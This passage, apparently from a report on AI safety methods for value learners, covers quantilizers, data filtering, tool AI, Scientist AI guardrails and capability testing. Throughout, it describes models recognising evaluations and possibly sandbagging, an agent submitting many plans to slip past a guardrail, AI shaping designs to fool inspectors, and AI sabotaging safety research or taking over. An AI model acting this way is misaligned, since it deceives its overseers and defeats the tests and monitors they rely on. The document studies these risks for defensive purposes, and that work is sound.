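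| q | Chance of nuts in a week, at most | Expected harm, at most | Average proxy reward, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 3.37 |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 less than doubles the proxy reward but makes the worst case 100 times worse. The family can also choose *q* based on the risk it accepts. If it will tolerate nuts in one week out of 2,000, *q* must be at least 0.2.

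Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The system can choose a harmful menu only if one is among its *n* samples, so its expected harm is at most *n* times that of the base policy. Limiting only the KL divergence from the base policy gives a much weaker guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, about 2.3. But another policy with the same divergence could serve nuts in 32% of weeks, because KL divergence allows one rare action to become much more likely if everything else stays nearly the same.

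### Weaknesses of the quantilizer's bound

The simple bound can fail when the proxy overlooks benefits as well as harms. Suppose 90% of shopping trips include a check of the labels, which is worth 1 point that the proxy doesn't count. The quickest 10% skip the check and lose 10 points, which the proxy also doesn't count, and it scores these trips highest because they are quick. The average overlooked reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the simple bound would limit the loss of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 point. But that quantilizer takes only the quick trips and loses 10 points. Carey proves a more general bound that covers this case, but it is useful only if the developer knows how large the overlooked benefits can be.

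Repeated choices cause another problem. If the assistant quantilizes each of seven dinners separately with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence of dinners can become ten million times more likely. Choosing the whole week's menu at once keeps the factor at ten, but then the assistant can't react if someone falls ill on Wednesday unless the plan already covers that.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, an agent that maximised the proxy did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. Only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat simple imitation, though, and those for the other two tasks did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theory. A developer should check that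 a quantilizer beats its own base policy before accepting any extra risk.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

Suppose that one in a million of the base policy's actions has a proxy reward more than 1,000 points too high, and that one in a trillion has a proxy reward more than a million points too high. A policy that raises the one-in-a-million group to 1% of its actions gains at least 10 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the one-in-a-trillion group to one action in 100,000 gains just as much with a divergence of 0.00015. If the errors had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence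 of 0.08 could raise the average error by only about 0.4 points.

Under the conditions of the theorem, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays no better than the base policy's. The assistant is then useless rather than destructive, because it behaves almost exactly like the base policy. But a rare action that the proxy overrates could still be disastrous if it did enough harm.

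Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search all possible inputs, and later reward models may differ.

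A developer can avoid the problem by capping the proxy reward. If no menu can score above 10, the proxy can't overrate one by a million points. But a cap is a drawback when the stakes really are extreme. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. A quantilizer needs no cap, because with q = 0.1 it can make a one-in-a-million action at most ten times more likely, however high the action scores.

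However, light-tailed errors aren't enough to make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. But Gao and colleagues observed the true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues say this is probably because the errors are not independent and the answers that a proxy overrates most tend to be worse in other ways.

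### Measuring distance by where the system ends up

Small changes in each decision can add up. Suppose the family earns $50 a day and the base policy spends $40 or $60 with equal probability. An assistant that spends $60 on 60% of days has a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.02 per decision. After a year, the family will have about $730 less, a balance the base policy would almost never produce.

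Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, such as a given bank balance. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily. In three of the simulated environments that Pan and colleagues had used, they trained agents under both kinds of limit. These are the true rewards for the chi-squared versions, where a number closer to zero is better:

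| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

The glucose agent most clearly shows the difference between limiting an agent's actions and limiting the situations it reaches. Its proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The agent can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's glucose still ends up far outside the healthy range. Limiting how far the situations it reaches can differ from those reached by the base policy prevents this.

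For each method, these figures use the best limit strength the researchers found, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A developer would need independent ratings to do the same. The new measure is also harder to calculate, so the researchers trained an extra network to estimate it. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but a system such as an assistant that manages a bank account for a year needs the new one.

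Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and both gains are in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the true reward is sure to improve as long as the divergence is below about 11. The developer can estimate *r* by having the family rate a sample of ordinary weeks before optimisation begins.

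### Base policies that imitate people

All these limits depend on the base policy being acceptable. A model that imitates people also imitates their mistakes, and a quantilizer may make those mistakes up to 1/q times more common. If one family in 200 leaves a frail grandparent without a meal in a typical week, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do so in one week out of 20. The developer can first remove known harms from the base policy, for example by deleting every menu that contains nuts. This lowers the bound in proportion, but doesn't help with harms nobody has thought of.

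Rare harms are also hard to measure. If the developer sees no accidents in 3,000 weeks of the base policy, they can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about one in 1,000 per week. With q = 0.1, the system's accident rate is then guaranteed only to be below about one in 100 per week, at the same confidence.

Imitation also limits what the assistant can achieve. If only one in a billion of the plans that people would make solves a problem, the assistant needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find one, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Using the improved assistant as the next base policy doesn't avoid this, because the factors multiply, so two rounds with *q* = 0.1 can make a harm 100 times more likely. These limits therefore work better for tasks that people already do fairly well, such as planning dinners, than for tasks that nobody has managed.

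### What the limit leaves intact

Limiting optimisation restricts how the system uses its understanding of values but does not change that understanding. The assistant's reward model predicts Anna's tastes equally well whether the assistant searches four menus or a million. The limit can therefore reduce the risk from a flawed proxy without making it harder for the system to reach the capability floor. Removing concepts from the system can damage its understanding of values.

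The limit can also help preserve deference. If the base policy turns off the complaints button once in a million weeks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000 weeks, even if doing so would greatly increase its proxy reward.

But because the knowledge is still there, anyone who can change the number of menus from four to a million can remove the limit in seconds. A developer who relies on the limit must therefore make sure it stays in place.

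## Limiting what the system knows and what it can act on

Search limits are easy to remove, but giving a system knowledge it never acquired takes much more work. Another way to make a value learner safer is therefore to limit its capability profile, meaning its level of skill in each domain. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes systems that are very capable at their task but too weak in other areas to cause a catastrophe.

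### The Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities

Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of capabilities are dangerous, and others are too weak to deliver the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. The region between them is the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", a version of the workable range with many dimensions instead of one.

A system with uneven abilities can be both useful and safe in cases where one with even abilities can't. Suppose the household assistant needs a score of at least 7 out of 10 for understanding people and at least 3 for skill with computers, and becomes dangerous when the two scores add up to more than 12. An assistant equally good at both would need 7 for each, and the total of 14 would make it dangerous. An assistant with scores of 8 and 3 can do the job and stay under the limit, with a total of 11.

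Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a suitable profile because it helps biologists and can't cause a catastrophe on its own. General-purpose systems are a harder case. In early 2025 their skills were uneven by accident, so that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. Mateusz did not know how long such gaps would last, so a developer who relies on one should create it deliberately.

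Tools count as part of the profile. A model that knows nothing about banking may learn quickly once it has a search engine, and software that lets it act over many steps can add skills. Mateusz therefore assesses the whole system, not just the model.

### A drug researcher that does not understand people

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It searches the literature and the internet, chooses which chemicals to explore by computer, and tests the best candidates on cells or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. It has to understand research papers, turn them into chemical searches, and correct faults during an experiment.

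The assistant must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, because that skill would help it persuade people. It also must not know enough computer engineering to copy itself to another machine. A person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs, and the search favours drugs similar to ones that people have already tested. Promising drugs still go through full trials on animals and people.

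This assistant doesn't need to model psychology because its operators can describe the goal in chemical terms, such as binding to a certain protein without killing liver cells. Patients and doctors decide later whether the benefits are worth the side effects. The household assistant can't leave such judgments to others, because its task is to find out what Anna's family wants. A ban on modelling psychology would put it below the capability floor.

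A partial ban is difficult too, because the knowledge that lets the assistant take Anna's impatience about food into account would also help it sell her more cake.

### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into systems that do not model people at all, mainly because modeling people makes a system's work harder to check. They imagine asking an AI to design the public transport for a new city. The developers test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI knows a lot about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI that also knows what people approve of may have found a bad design that looks good.

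A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of the designs an AI produces are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 67% chance of being good. If the AI models the inspectors well enough to get 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 14%. To bring it back to 67%, 57% of the AI's designs would have to be good.

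A model of people also makes it easier for a system to hide what it is doing or to predict which mistakes its overseers will make. It makes bugs more dangerous too. A sign error that makes a puzzle-solving machine pursue the opposite of its goal just makes it bad at puzzles, but the same error in a machine that knows what people value could make it pursue what they hate.

Avoiding models of people does not remove all of these problems. Developers who reject bad designs and adjust the system until it produces one that looks good may select a system that fools them. But this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when they revise the system and not during every search.

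The main drawback is that the system cannot tell what people want. Someone has to turn each task into a specification that doesn't depend on people, and such specifications usually leave out something important. Even the transport problem involves people, since a planner has to know how far passengers will walk. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. A value learner has to model people, so this conclusion is a reason not to try to make it safer by giving it a crude model of them.

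### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a compromise that limits how an AI models minds but could still let it understand physical objects and technology well enough to do important work. Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist kind as one that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows, and compares it to the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads.

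The approved class might include a somewhat better model of what the programmers intend, provided it was not good enough for the system to manipulate them. A value learner could use a similar exception. The assistant might keep a table of how much each family member likes each dish, without modeling how their minds work. But it could not work out from the table whether Anna picks cake because she likes it or because she is impatient, so the developer would have to supply that information.

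The genie would also need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a person, even indirectly by modelling something that people affect. In a home, people affect almost everything, so even predicting when the milk will run out means predicting who will drink it.

Arbital acknowledges that the restriction is severe and rules out many obvious ways of identifying human values. A comment on the page objects that people would not accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. It also argues that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault, which will cause trouble in some other way. This second objection is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone. But the restriction still helps, because a value learner always has some errors in its values and can do less damage with them if it is bad at manipulation.

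This restriction is harder to apply to today's language models because they learn about people from their training text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an artificial world would be less likely to form models of people. A developer who starts with a language model can instead try to remove its other dangerous knowledge and keep its knowledge of human values.

### Filtering the training data

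O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject if developers remove that subject from its training data. They chose biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest to determine which to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strongest version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, about 8.4% of those in the main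 training stage.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo. A few hundred steps of further training on relevant text can usually restore a dangerous ability when developers add safeguards after the main training. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. That much training takes little computing, but the text may be hard to get. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

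### Filtering single words

A document filter removes a whole page because of one bad paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of biology. In the most effective version, they used a classifier to find the medical tokens and replaced them with a blank marker.

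The largest model trained this way predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to about a 30-fold cut in computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Filtering was more effective on larger models.

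A model can learn to recognise medical questions without having been trained on medical text. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine. A household assistant built this way could send every medical question to a doctor, but it might not treat chest pain as more urgent than a sore knee.

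Filtering can therefore remove knowledge that a value learner needs. An assistant for healthy adults can do without medical knowledge, but one that looks after a frail grandparent has to know which foods interfere with which tablets. The developer should repeat the capability-floor tests on the filtered model.

Knowledge of how to manipulate people is much harder to remove than medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. Manipulation appears in novels, advertisements and family emails, which also show what people care about. A filter strict enough to remove it would probably remove much of what a value learner needs to know.

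### Knowledge from elsewhere

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on those asked with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Another method, circuit breaking, prevented models from using the supplied text by disrupting their internal processing of the forbidden topic. But no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

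A search engine can supply the same information without anyone intending it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Mateusz's drug researcher has this weakness, because it is supposed to know little psychology but is allowed to search the internet. A developer who relies on filtering also has to limit what the system can look up.

The system might also work out what was missing. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from a few French phrases in English documents. They worry that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses. In their own experiments, however, filtering worked better on larger models. That trend may not continue in the strongest current models, which are far larger than even O'Brien and colleagues' models. Even if it reverses, a model that has to work out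 forbidden knowledge step by step may reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

### Learning only from records

Developers can also let a value learner understand people well but restrict how it affects them. The simplest way is to train it only on recorded data, such as books, legal codes or a year of a family's grocery orders. The learner then can't run cruel experiments or change people's tastes to make them easier to predict, because nothing it does affects the data.

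A learner limited to recorded data also can't ask questions or see what happens in unusual situations. If someone in the family falls ill one week in 50, ten weeks of records have only an 18% chance of including such a week. A learner that could ask would need only one question. Records also go out of date, so last year's orders won't show that Anna became a vegetarian this March. A learner limited to recorded data may therefore need more capability than one that can ask questions to learn the same values.

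The protection ends once something optimises the learned reward model. A reward model that no longer learns relies only on recorded data, so no new data can correct its mistakes. Gao and colleagues showed that enough optimisation against such a model lowers the true reward. If the developer attaches the model to an agent and later retrains it on the agent's logs, the risk of manipulation returns, because the agent's actions then affect the training data.

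### Scoring plans without carrying them out

A value model can also score plans for people to carry out. Holden Karnofsky proposed "Tool AI" of this kind in 2012, as Mateusz recounts. Like an agent, a tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal, but it displays and explains the result instead of carrying out the action. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route but does not drive the car. Similarly, the household assistant would rank ten menus and Anna would order the food.

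A tool can't turn off the complaints button or empty the bank account, so its mistakes do harm only if a person acts on them. It can still understand people as well as any other system. But using it takes more of people's time, and Mateusz expects this to undermine the restriction. An assistant that does the shopping is more useful than one that gives advice, so owners have a reason to get around the restriction. For example, they might technically comply by adding a button that approves everything. A capable enough system might also find that acting for itself would help it achieve its user's goals.

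Heavy optimisation is a problem for tools too, because Anna sees only a short summary of the top-ranked menu and may not notice that the value model overrates it. If people's approval also trains the model, it may learn to write summaries that win approval.

Attaching the tool to an agent removes the protection. In Karnofsky's description, both kinds of system make the same calculation and differ only in what they do with the answer, so changing "display the best menu" to "order the best menu" might take one line of code. The developer then needs other limits, such as a spending cap of $150 a week that the shop enforces. The cap limits how much the system can spend, but the system could still order nuts without exceeding it.

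### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for separating understanding from action. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set it out in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues that the safest AI has no goals of its own. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI limits the goals and the means but not the intelligence, which makes it almost the opposite of stunting.

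The system's core is a "Predictor" that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main features of the Predictor's training. One is that the data distinguish facts from claims. If Anna writes that she wishes she ate more salad, the system records that she wrote this and treats whether it is true as a separate question. The Predictor then has to explain what people say instead of imitating it, which should keep it from adopting their goals.

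The other is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not choose between versions based on what happened after they used them. A Predictor trained this way may predict that an answer would please Anna, but its training doesn't reward it for pleasing her.

The 2026 paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

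P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper also proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

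Coordination is essential to this argument. If a disaster requires ten safety checks to fail, and each fails independently one time in ten, all ten fail one time in 10 billion. But one false belief could make them all fail together. A Predictor that wrongly believed Anna's child had outgrown the nut allergy would approve nuts every time.

The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns hidden goals, not honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also leave out whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. These exclusions matter a great deal for value learning, where the usual fear is that a system without hidden goals will still get people's values wrong. Nor do they promise that the Predictor will find moral truth. The Predictor can estimate whether Anna would call a plan cruel, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give her opinion.

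Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends blocking an action if it probably violates any plausible reading of the safety rules. This protects people when the rules are unclear, but it makes the agent less useful. For example, an assistant told "Do not harm the children" might never be allowed to serve dessert, because the rule could plausibly cover sugar.

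An agent can also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 3,000 different harmful plans has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the Predictor for other work. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent checks and operational controls. In the household, the simplest control would be to stop the assistant and call Anna after three rejected plans.

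The practical drawbacks are still unknown. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, whose first use would be as a guardrail for other companies' models.

### How each limit affects the floor and the ceiling

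A developer can combine several of these limits. For the household assistant, filtering out knowledge of hacking and restricting access to accounts would do little to stop it from learning what the family wants, but preventing it from modeling people would make that learning impossible.

| Limit | Effect on reaching the floor | Effect on the ceiling | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power and memory | Makes it harder | None, but keeps the system further below it | Someone restores the computing power |
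| No models of people | Puts most value learners below it | Raises it, mainly by making manipulation harder | The system models people through the things they affect |
| Filtered training data | Little, unless the task needs the missing knowledge | Raises it for harms that depend on that knowledge | A prompt or search engine supplies the knowledge |
| Recorded data only | Makes it harder, because the system can't ask | Raises it during learning | An agent exploits errors in the finished model |
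| Scoring plans without acting | Little | Raises it while people check the plans | People stop checking or attach an agent |
| Scientist AI | Little in theory, but untested | Raises it for harms caused by hidden goals | The Predictor makes an honest mistake, or an agent searches for its errors |
| Restricted access to accounts and devices | Makes it easier, because fewer values matter | Raises it | The system does harm with the access it still has |
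| Limited optimisation | None | Raises it | Someone changes the setting |

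## Checking the limit and deciding when to raise it

A developer who relies on any of these limits has to check that the system is as weak as intended. Tests give only a lower bound on what it can do. If the household assistant fails to break into the family's bank account in 50 attempts, someone with a better prompt, extra tools or a week of further training might still get it to succeed.

### What a capability test can miss

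AISI limited each task in its tests of hacking skill to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this limit makes the tests understate what the models can do. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and recent models benefit most from a larger allowance. More elaborate software for running a model as an agent would probably add to their abilities too.

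Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in capability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the later version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Anyone who had certified the model on the earlier version's results would have missed that ability.

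Sometimes a low score means that the model gave up. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* reports an experiment in which Goodhart Labs asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do difficult mathematics in its head. When a calculation tool was available, the model almost never cheated by using it, but it stopped within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs, compared with 6 of 19 without the tool. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The model also got fewer answers right when the tool was available. Goodhart Labs thinks it was saving effort rather than deliberately hiding its ability.

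A developer should try hard to make the system do what the limit is meant to prevent, by trying many prompts, adding any tools an outsider could add, and training a copy of the system on the forbidden task. As O'Brien and colleagues noted, a few hundred steps of training can restore an ability that a model seemed to lack. If the score on the forbidden task is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the system can probably do more than it did in testing.

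### Models that recognise tests

Careful testing may not help if the system behaves differently during tests. Cheema defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and evaluation invariance as how much its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A developer mainly needs invariance, because test results are still reliable if the system recognises every test but behaves as it would anywhere else.

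AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One finding is that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

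Mythos 5.2 did not necessarily behave differently in 96% of runs, since awareness shaped a choice less than half the time in Anthropic's own audits. But a cautious developer can work out the worst case. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 test runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 0.3%. But if the system suspected a test in 96% of those runs, and behaved well in them only for that reason, just the other 40 runs count. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

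Awareness can also distort measurements of capability. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, warns that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly. It might do so because someone told it to, because it was reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because doing badly might improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

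More realistic tests help, and the developer of a household assistant can build them from weeks of real family requests. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of whether models know they are being tested are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than anyone notices. For the worst harms, limits that don't depend on the system's behaviour are safer. For example, a spending cap that the shop enforces works whether or not the assistant knows it is being tested.

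### How much margin to leave

Capability measurements also contain statistical error. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which using AI doubles the pace of its AI research. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of 100 re-estimates came out at 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. A limit gives little protection if doubtful cases count as safe, so the developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval.

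The allowances for different kinds of error multiply:

measured level × statistical error × missed ability × growth before the next check ≤ ceiling

Suppose the assistant can complete computer tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and would become dangerous at eight hours. The upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is 1.5 hours, and the developer thinks better prompts and tools could double that to 3 hours. If the supplier keeps updating the underlying model, the assistant's skill may grow further. In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the assistant could reach six hours after 4.7 months and twelve after 9.4, so the developer would have to repeat the test at least every six and a half months. Even that may not be often enough, because later models exceeded AISI's trend.

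A frozen model needs a smaller allowance for growth because only the tools and prompts around it can improve. But no such calculation accounts for sudden changes in behaviour or a system that hides most of its ability.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

This checking takes effort, and limiting a system makes it less useful, so a developer needs some idea of what the limited stage is for. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith described an "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Systems in this range need much more ability than those in Maxwell's sweet spot, which only had to understand human values.

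Carlsmith's argument depends on two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable, until people can no longer control the results. In the other, AI systems help make stronger systems safe, and those systems then help with the next generation. Systems in this second loop could do alignment research, look for signs of misbehaviour, strengthen computer security or help governments verify agreements. The household assistant's developer could apply the same idea on a small scale by using a limited model to search for menus that the assistant's reward model overrates, then correcting these errors before allowing the assistant a wider search.

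Precautions can raise the upper end of the range. Better computer security could make it safe to use a system that would otherwise be able to escape. The range may also differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that helping people coordinate may take less capability than alignment research.

He calls the ability to hold off on building more capable systems "capability restraint". If people can hold back for only a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot is a good place to do it, because AI systems can then do much of the work. With 100 people working on safety, a six-month pause would yield 50 person-years of research. If AI systems were also doing the work of another 1,000 people, the same pause would yield 550.

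But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of restraint available is always fixed. An early pause might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building the institutions they need. He also sees why others would distrust a developer who races toward disaster while promising to stop at the last moment. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than earlier stages, because the precautions may be the only thing stopping the systems from taking over.

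There may also be no sweet spot, if systems become able to overpower people before they can do much for safety, or it may be too narrow to use. If it covers a fourfold increase in capability, and capability doubles every 4.7 months, developers will pass through it in about nine months unless they slow down. People may also fail to get good work out of the systems, either because they can't judge the results or because the systems sabotage safety research while doing other work well.

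Carlsmith expects that developers who keep building stronger systems will eventually leave the sweet spot. Beyond it, AI systems could disempower people, who would have to rely on the systems not wanting to. Time spent at a limited capability level is therefore most useful if it improves how well later systems learn and follow human values.

### Rogero and Greenblatt

Rogero thinks that a system smart enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel is "an unstable equilibrium at best". He was responding to a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about systems that outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. Rogero argues that such systems, running quickly and in large numbers, might already be able to take over.

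Rogero also expects these systems to discover any flaws in their own goals. Instructions are full of conflicts, and a system that asked a person about every one would get nothing done. To settle conflicts itself, a system has to be good at reconciling competing values. He thinks a system that can do this for people's values can probably do it for its own, especially if its job is to spend years of subjective time studying what motivates AIs. Even if some level of capability avoids the problem, he expects companies to race past it.

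Greenblatt agrees that if people handed all safety research to a group of AI systems, those systems would be able to take over, almost by definition. But he thinks people could get a lot of help from weaker systems without handing everything over, and that help might let them align systems just capable enough to take charge of the research. He also asks why Rogero assumes the systems would have bad goals, since such goals might not arise, or careful training might prevent them. Rogero answers that anyone who could build a powerful system without bad goals would not need its help to solve alignment.

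They disagree partly about how much capability the work requires. Evidence from recent systems supports Greenblatt up to a point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, noted that Mythos 5.2 solves most of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of academic work, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. Systems can evidently do much of the research before they can do all of it. But METR saw the clearest gains on tasks whose results people can verify. One commenter on Rogero's post compared alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock underneath, where AI systems might clear the sand quickly but make no progress on the rock.

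They also disagree about whether weak systems are easier to align. Greenblatt thinks it may be much easier to align systems slightly better than top experts than vastly superhuman ones. Rogero thinks the fundamental problem is that nobody can give an AI system a specific goal, and that this is equally true of weak systems. They could both be partly right, because people can survive a weak system's mistakes and learn from them. If a developer gets the household assistant's goals wrong, it cooks some bad dinners and the developer adjusts the training. Trial and error is far less useful with a system so powerful that people might not survive its first mistake.

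Rogero and Greenblatt disagree most clearly about partial alignment. According to Rogero, it does almost nothing to make greater capability safe until developers have very nearly solved the whole problem. Greenblatt sets a lower standard, which is that systems do not scheme against people and robustly try to do what people intend, even on tasks that are hard to check. This standard suits a limited value learner, because an assistant that is slightly wrong about Anna's tastes can be useful for years if it accepts correction. Rogero's view is more convincing for a system that optimises hard and nobody can correct, since a small error may then cause a disaster. Partial alignment is therefore worth more while a limit is in force, and a developer who raises the limit relies more heavily on the system having learned the right values.

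### A learner that corrects itself

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a LessWrong post, is more hopeful about capability. It argues that an AI system whose values are close enough to people's will want to correct the remaining errors, and that a more capable system will do so better. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up fully aligned, just as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

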